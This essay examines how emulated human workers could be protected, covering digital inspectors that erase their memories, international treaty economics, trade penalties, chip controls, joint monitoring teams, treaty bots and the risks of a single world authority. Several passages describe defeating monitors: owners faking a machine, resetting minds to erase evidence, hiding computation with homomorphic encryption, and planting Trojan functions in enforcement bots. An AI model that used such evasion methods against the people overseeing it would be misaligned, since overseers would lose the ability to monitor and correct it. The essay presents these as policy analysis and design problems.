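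Emulations should be easier to examine than other digital minds, because a faithful emulation would process pain the same way as the brain it came from. Inspectors could look for the patterns that neuroscientists associate with pain in humans. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that even shallow mind-reading would help courts better detect pain, intent and lies. A court could also consult a copy of an emulation archived just before an event to find out what the emulation had known and intended.

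An owner could tamper with both kinds of evidence. An owner who can alter an emulation may be able to remove the signs of pain without removing the pain, so inspectors would need the original scan for comparison. An owner could also return a tortured worker to a state saved before the torture began. The worker would then sincerely tell an inspector that nothing had happened. Inspectors could discover the missing time only from a reliable record of every reset.

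Inspectors would also have to keep up with the workers they monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, offers a precedent for permanent inspectors in American meat production, where producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. But a worker running at a thousand times human speed lives through nearly six weeks in an hour. A human inspector could miss a whole job during a lunch break, so the inspector would have to be a digital mind too.

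### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest how a digital inspector could search a private machine without revealing legitimate secrets. The inspection might go as follows:

1. The authorities publish the inspector's code, and the owner checks it.
2. The inspector gets full access to the machine.
3. It looks for criminal activity.
4. It reports whether it found any.
5. It discards its memories of the inspection.

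If the owner has broken no law, outsiders learn only that fact. A daily inspection with a yes-or-no answer would release 365 bits of information a year, about as much as 46 characters of plain text.

Hanson's version in *Rules* uses a short-lived copy of a police officer. The copy works in isolation, examines private data in as much detail as it likes, and ends quietly if it finds nothing illegal. An inspector who ran at the same speed as the workers and spent an hour on each worker's day would add about 4 percent to running costs. Inspecting one day in a hundred, chosen at random, would add only 0.04 percent.

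The police copy would need an exemption from the compulsory final save, because its saved file would contain everything it had seen. A government could recruit only officers who regard a copy's deletion as losing an hour of memory. It could instead encrypt the saved file and ban restarting it for many years, but owners would then have to trust the government with their secrets. An inspector without feelings would avoid the problem, if it could still recognize mistreatment.

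### Who wrote the inspector, and what can it see?

Publishing the code lets owners look for hidden functions, such as one that copies trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this danger for "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements. One party might hide a "Trojan horse" too subtle for the other to detect. They suggest that the less sophisticated party write the program and the more sophisticated one check it, which works only if the less sophisticated party can write a good enough program. An association of small employers and emulated workers might likewise write the inspector and let the government check it. Hanson's police officer is harder to vet because nobody can read a scanned brain like a program. Owners would have to test other copies of the officer and hope that the one sent to inspect them behaved the same way.

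An owner could deceive a digital inspector that runs on the owner's computer, because the inspector sees only what that computer shows it. The owner could present a convincing imitation of a different machine whose workers were content. Sealed hardware could sign a statement that the inspector was examining the real machine, but someone would still have to visit in person to check that the seals were intact and that there was no second machine in the next room.

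Encryption could hide how a mind is treated even from an honest inspector with full access. Encrypting a file hides a stored mind, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the mind to run it, and the inspector could see it then. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without ever decrypting it, though it is currently far slower than ordinary computing. If it made running an emulation a thousand times as expensive, nobody would use it to get cheap labor. But Hanson's $10-a-year mind would then cost $10,000 a year, which a rich sadist could afford. Bostrom and Shulman say only that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. This leaves a serious gap in their case for an inspector, because the worst abuses are the least likely to depend on profit.

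A government could forbid any computing that its inspectors cannot read. The draft treaty has a similar rule for AI chips. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about how an owner is using the chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. With emulations, officials would have to save whatever was running first, or they might kill a captive worker. A complete ban would also deprive workers of encryption, which can stop an owner from reading or altering their minds. The law could allow encryption for workers who hold their own keys and agree to private interviews.

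### Privacy and oppression

An inspector with full access to an emulation's computer can see its home, letters and thoughts. Discarding the inspector's memories protects trade secrets and spares people embarrassment, but it doesn't protect them from bad laws. If a government made dissent a crime, the inspector could still report every dissident. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that better coordination technology could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow.

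Even a well-meaning government would accuse many innocent people. Suppose there are ten million private machines, one in 10,000 hides a captive, and inspectors are right 99.9 percent of the time. They would find 999 of the 1,000 guilty owners and wrongly accuse about 10,000 innocent ones. A second inspection would reduce the false accusations to about ten if its errors were independent of the first inspection's errors. Two copies of the same inspector would probably make the same mistakes, so the second inspector should belong to a different clan or have a different design.

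Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards for AI verification, including limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement. The first would exempt most of the places where someone could hide a captive. The second seems essential. Acting on an inspector's report could require approval from both a court and a body elected by emulations. A constitution could also limit the crimes that inspectors may report to a short list, such as imprisonment, torture and unauthorized copying. A government that wanted to hunt dissidents would then have to change both the constitution and the published code, and everyone could see the changes.

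Registered workers need a less intrusive check. An official could move each of them to a neutral machine for ten minutes a month, about 0.02 percent of their time, and ask whether they wanted to leave. Together with a record of resets, this would probably catch much of the abuse by employers who operate openly. To find hidden captives, a government would have to search private machines at random, which its voters might reasonably refuse to allow. It could search machines abroad only if the governments there let its inspectors in.

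## Does protection need a worldwide agreement or a single world authority?

Governments would probably admit foreign inspectors only under an agreement that bound both sides. Hanson and Hughes thought that a high legal wage would need global governance. In separate papers, Bostrom and Shulman argue more broadly that unchecked competition could eventually eliminate much of what humans value, and that preventing this might take a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. Either a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom thinks that civilization will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

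### The argument and its premises

Bostrom's 2004 paper gives the fuller version of the argument, which has five premises:

1. Some ways of running minds are more productive but leave out much of what makes life good.
2. Some people will choose them, and nobody can reliably prevent this.
3. Those people will multiply until everyone else has only a tiny share of the world's resources.
4. A jurisdiction that discourages them will lose ground to jurisdictions that don't.
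5. Private spending on good lives will not make up the difference.

If all five hold, only an authority without outside competitors can protect good lives for long. It could tax the productive alternatives and subsidize the lives worth protecting, instead of banning the alternatives. Bostrom prefers this approach because people would still use the alternatives where they bring the greatest returns.

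Bostrom says there is no strong reason to accept or reject the idea that competition favors bad outcomes. He describes one future of constant drudgery and another in which emulations outsource more and more of their thinking. They rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one that makes their decisions. An emulation that still does these things itself loses out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich society with nobody conscious in it. But he admits that the modules might have to fit each other so closely that a roughly human combination remains the most efficient. Among labor protections, competition works against sixteen hours' daily rest but barely against the final save.

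The claim that some people will choose a productive way of life seems the strongest, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply. Checking each copy against its original could eliminate copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, and preventing that might require a completely static society.

A population that copies itself freely can outgrow its resources. Bostrom notes that such a population can grow exponentially, while resources would grow only as a power of time even if civilization expanded in every direction at the speed of light.

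The claim that a protective jurisdiction must fall behind is easier to dispute. How far it falls behind depends on the cost of the protection. In the earlier growth race, a jurisdiction with a cheap protection was only slightly behind after a year.

Bostrom's doubts about private spending rest partly on a free-rider problem. Suppose it costs 5 million units to keep good lives going, and a million people each value this at 10 units. Together they value it at twice its cost, but a person who gives 10 units gets only 0.00002 units' worth of benefit from the gift. A government can solve this problem at home by taxing everyone, but the same problem arises between governments.

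Shulman instead expects superorganisms to dominate first and then compete with each other. Any real gain in productivity would let a superorganism expand enormously, and falling behind could push it below subsistence, so each would be under pressure to adopt software changes that raised output, even changes that risked insanity or altered its values. After enough such changes, earlier generations might see nothing of value in the population. This argument depends on the intense loyalty that Hanson doubts, so it is less secure than Bostrom's.

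Both arguments are easier to accept because "singleton" is such a broad term. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance of leading powers and even a self-enforcing moral code. He may be right that costly protections need worldwide enforcement, but that doesn't mean they need a world government.

### Can coordination reach that far?

Hanson's doubts about superorganisms apply even more strongly to a whole world. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he adds that finding and correcting differences in values could take a lot of resources, and that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. This is a good objection to a singleton built on shared values, but a weaker one to a treaty, because its members only have to prefer it to the alternative.

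Hanson discusses world government more directly in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. He says he has long thought it fairly likely that a world government will eventually form, but existing forms of government don't seem up to the task. They appear less competent and less accountable at larger scales, and many people would regard a world government as illegitimate. He thinks that if one were created, it probably wouldn't last.

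Hanson's own invention, futarchy, might change this. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Hanson hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments, but he now worries about a competent world government with bad goals. A government that aimed only to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while civilization shrank comfortably towards extinction. The goal would also matter more than competence for emulated workers, because a world futarchy that maximized output would have the same reason as any firm to delete short-lived copies.

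### Why a treaty might stay small

No higher court can force a country to join a treaty, so each member has to prefer being inside. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models how many countries can sustain full cooperation on these terms. If z countries cooperate, then:

payoff for cooperating = d × z − c

payoff for not cooperating = b × z

Here c is the cost of cooperating, and b and d measure how much each cooperating country benefits the others. Suppose there are three jurisdictions, and cooperating means requiring the 30 percent reserve. Their voters care about emulated workers everywhere, so each jurisdiction gains whenever another adopts the rule. In one of Barrett's examples, b and d are 3 and c is 4:

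| Jurisdictions with the rule | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | – |

Two jurisdictions will sign together, since each gets 2 instead of 0. The third then gets 6 by staying out and only 5 by joining. The other two could threaten to abandon the treaty unless the third joins, but abandoning it would cut their own payoffs from 2 to 0, so the threat isn't credible.

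Barrett found that a treaty can attract more members even when each would gain more by leaving while the others stay. If c rises from 4 to 7, that gain rises from 1 unit to 4, yet all three jurisdictions now sign. If one left, the other two would get −1 each by continuing, so they would give up too, and everybody would get 0 instead of 2. Their threat to give up is now credible because the treaty is worth so little to them without the third member. The total gain from full cooperation has also fallen, from 15 units to 6.

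In Barrett's model, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than c ÷ d. In one of his examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but by his formula each gains only one unit. Treaties therefore tend to be small when cooperation would do the most good. This is true even if every country keeps its promises, because international law does not force countries to make them.

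The model fits labor protection imperfectly because Barrett designed it for public goods such as the ozone layer. A jurisdiction outside a labor treaty would also take customers from the treaty's members. Suppose c is 4 again and each of the two members loses 3 units this way. They would then get −1 each and abandon the treaty, so the third jurisdiction would do better to join. Undercutting can therefore hold a treaty together if everyone values the result. But if voters in the third jurisdiction don't care about emulations at all, it will stay out anyway and the treaty will collapse.

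A treaty among the main powers might still protect most workers for a while. An article on VoxEU recommends that climate negotiators deal only with the twenty or so largest emitters, and predicts that emissions would fall even if the talks produced two or three competing treaties. The main powers would probably also host most of the hardware for emulations. However, a small jurisdiction outside the treaty could import a few trained workers and grow much faster than a small polluter can. The more the members' protections slowed their own growth, the sooner that jurisdiction would overtake them.

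### Trade penalties and payments

Members of an agreement can make staying out less attractive by refusing to trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned members from trading these chemicals, or products that used them, with countries that had not signed. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market for countries still outside, until staying out was barely practical. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus has suggested a similar club for climate policy, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

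Suppose that each trading partner is worth 1 unit to a jurisdiction in the example:

| Members | Member, free trade | Outsider, free trade | Member, trade ban | Outsider, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | – | 7 | – |

Under free trade, the third jurisdiction gets 8 if it stays outside and 7 if it joins. A ban reduces its payoff outside to 6, so it joins. But if nobody has joined yet, a jurisdiction that joins alone falls from 2 to −1. Having no members and having three members are both stable outcomes, and two jurisdictions have to join together to get from the first to the second.

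Economists call this a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a public good can at best create such a game. That would still be an improvement. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's later work, summarizes his view that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

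Each of the two members loses 1 unit from the ban for as long as the third stays out, so they may be tempted to drop it. But if the outsider was taking more than 1 unit of business from each of them, they would be better off keeping it. Trade penalties may therefore be more credible for labor protections than for climate policy. They would also be harder to enforce, because customs officers can find imported refrigerators more easily than they can trace the origin of an emailed contract.

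The Montreal Protocol was also an unusually easy case. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did, and that the difficulty was persuading poorer countries to join and keeping production from moving to non-members. In the labor example, by contrast, no jurisdiction would adopt the rule alone.

Poorer countries also needed payments, which could work here too. Under free trade, the third jurisdiction loses 1 unit by joining, but each of the other two gains 3. They could pay it 2 units and still gain. But every jurisdiction would then want to be the last to join.

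### Controlling chips, or following the largest power

Few companies can make the most advanced chips. If their governments agreed to supply only jurisdictions that accepted inspection, they could put pressure on the rest of the world without a worldwide agreement. An outsider could keep its existing machines, but if everyone else doubled their hardware each month, its share of the total would halve each month.

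This would work only as long as outsiders could not make suitable chips. Emulations that ran well on ordinary processors would escape the control, and an economy growing that fast might build its own chip factories within months. The supplying governments would therefore have the most leverage before emulations became cheap. They would also have to resist selling to outsiders at a high price, which is the same problem Barrett describes, but among fewer governments.

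A single dominant jurisdiction could also set terms. In the example, a jurisdiction loses 4 units and gains 3 by joining, so it will join if it would otherwise lose more than 1 unit of trade. One large market whose trade is worth 2 units to each of the others could get both to join by making trade conditional on it. But their workers would then depend on the choices of one government, which might profit from unprotected labor. Bostrom warns that a state with a decisive technological lead could harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. He thinks that a singleton, or single world authority, created in advance could divide the benefits more fairly, but that creating one by force against powerful opponents would be costly and risky.

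### Monitoring teams that forget

Governments that join an agreement need a way to catch violations without giving away military or commercial secrets. Shulman proposes joint monitoring teams made up of copies from each member's trusted lineage of emulations.

Suppose two powers that distrust each other each staff their government with copies of one well-tested mind. They put copies of both minds inside an open-source program that protects this team of monitors from tampering, and both powers can inspect the team's sensory feeds. The team then enters each country and tests everyone it covers for violations. Each monitor has its own way to alert the world, so neither side can silence the other's monitors. The team's messages are public, and short enough that it is hard to hide codes in them. The powers regularly restore the monitors to a saved state, which erases any secrets they have seen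 and prevents their loyalties from drifting.

This is better than trusting a single neutral inspector, because nobody has to be neutral. But restoring a monitor also erases its evidence. If one side's monitor raises an alarm and the other side's monitor denies there is a problem, the rest of the world needs a sealed record to decide who is right. A team restored every day would also miss slow changes, such as a hundred workers disappearing one at a time, unless it could leave itself notes.

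Shulman acknowledges that a treaty between such powers would fail without some such mechanism. His scheme also depends on minds with stable and well-understood values. Hanson's doubts about large organizations matter less here, because a monitor does one narrow job for a short time.

### Treaty bots

The treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman suggest could apply terms that require judgment and would be hard to write into an ordinary contract, such as a ban on cruelty to emulated workers. For many purposes, a bot would need at least human-level intelligence.

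Trusting a bot raises the same problems as trusting a digital inspector. One party may miss a flaw that the other has hidden, and the less sophisticated party may be unable to build a good enough bot itself. A government can more easily trust a bot for its own internal use because it can vet the bot's developers, which rival powers cannot do.

Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI would help the parties reach an agreement. AI might correct biased reasoning, such as each side's exaggerated idea of its own strength, but some negotiations fail because one side gains by threatening to walk away. A treaty bot can enforce a trade ban once the three jurisdictions have agreed on it, but they still have to decide who goes first and who gets paid.

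### What could go wrong with a world authority

A world authority strong enough to protect every emulation could also oppress them all. Shulman points out that a government could run one loyal copy for every other resident and watch everybody in detail. It could use these copies to defend a liberal constitution or to impose permanent totalitarian rule. Citing Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, he calls such rule an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently destroy most of civilization's potential.

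Copying would give a tyrant advantages that no human dictator has had. Guards restored to a saved state would never lose their loyalty, and an emulated ruler need not die of old age. Bostrom accepts that a singleton (a single world authority) might last forever if its surveillance and mind control were good enough.

He also lists what normally limits the damage when one state goes wrong. Competitors may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. None of this helps if the whole world has the same bad government. The Cato Institute similarly objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Emulated workers would lose even more than humans, because the right to move within a day is one of the few protections that easy transfer gives them.

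The online essay *Singleton* argues that a world government would make most large risks easier to manage, but that stable tyranny is an important exception. Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to want very stable institutions. If wars and revolutions sped up along with a digital society, nobody could expect to survive a normal lifetime of them. Suppose a society has an upheaval every 60 years while its economy doubles every 30. If both sped up until the economy doubled monthly, the upheavals would come every two months. This is a serious argument for a common peace, but such a peace would not require a single government to set everyone's working hours.

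A well-meaning world authority could also make a mistake permanent. Suppose each of ten independent jurisdictions has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding that short-lived copies have no interests. The chance that all ten make this mistake is about one in ten million, so a worker would almost certainly have somewhere better to go. With a single authority, there is a 20 percent chance that the worker would have nowhere better to go. Separate jurisdictions have less of an advantage if competition pushes them all towards the same mistake, as Bostrom and Shulman fear.

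In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson worries that stronger government would reduce competition between cultures, so harmful norms could drift further before anything corrected them. Places could improve or decline faster, depending on whether their goals were good or bad. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. It could, for example, guarantee every emulation the right to leave and let jurisdictions experiment with other rules.

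### Does agreement have to come first?

The Maritime Labour Convention came into force seven years after governments adopted it. An economy that doubled every month would double 84 times in that period. Hanson expects the emulation era to last only a year or two. If governments began to negotiate a treaty after emulations became cheap, it would probably come too late to help most of the workers.

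Governments might also find it easier to agree beforehand, when they would not yet know which of them would lead and few investors would have money in unprotected labor. Bostrom notes that support for world institutions has tended to follow disasters, as when the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. Waiting for a disaster would be a poor plan here, because by then the most ruthless jurisdiction might be able to refuse any terms.

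The case against acting early is that nobody yet knows what emulations would be like. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. A treaty could avoid this by fixing inspection rights and trade penalties in advance but requiring members to review the labor standards after, say, every three doublings of the economy, since reviews every few years would be far too slow.

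If governments do nothing, emulations might build a singleton themselves. Shulman thinks they would probably try to build one to escape unrestrained competition, if they could solve the coordination problem. But by then, selection might have given them values that humans would find alien. He therefore recommends influencing the character of the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

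### What settling space would change

Bostrom does not count a government of Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a colony there could draft contracts for customers on Earth and undercut protected workers. Bostrom and Shulman note that most of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth, and that a society with access to them could soon dwarf one without. They want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. Governments could permit launches only by those who accept the same inspections as everyone else.

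Other stars are too far away for this kind of undercutting. The nearest is over four light-years away, so a customer on Earth would wait more than eight years for work ordered there. But settlers could still mistreat their own workers, and they could use up resources in a race to claim more. Shulman believes a singleton would become infeasible once people had dispersed, so it would have to form before they left.

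Bostrom is more optimistic about keeping distant colonies within the law. A singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey a few basic rules and pass that desire on to their descendants. It would also need safety checks that improved with technology, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The checks would have to improve quickly, because if 1 percent of settlements defect in each generation, only 37 percent remain loyal after 100 generations. If that rate halves every generation, 98 percent do. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone settlement until it had the necessary technology. Any ship that left would need to carry its own monitoring team, since a report of abuse from even the nearest star would take four years to reach Earth.
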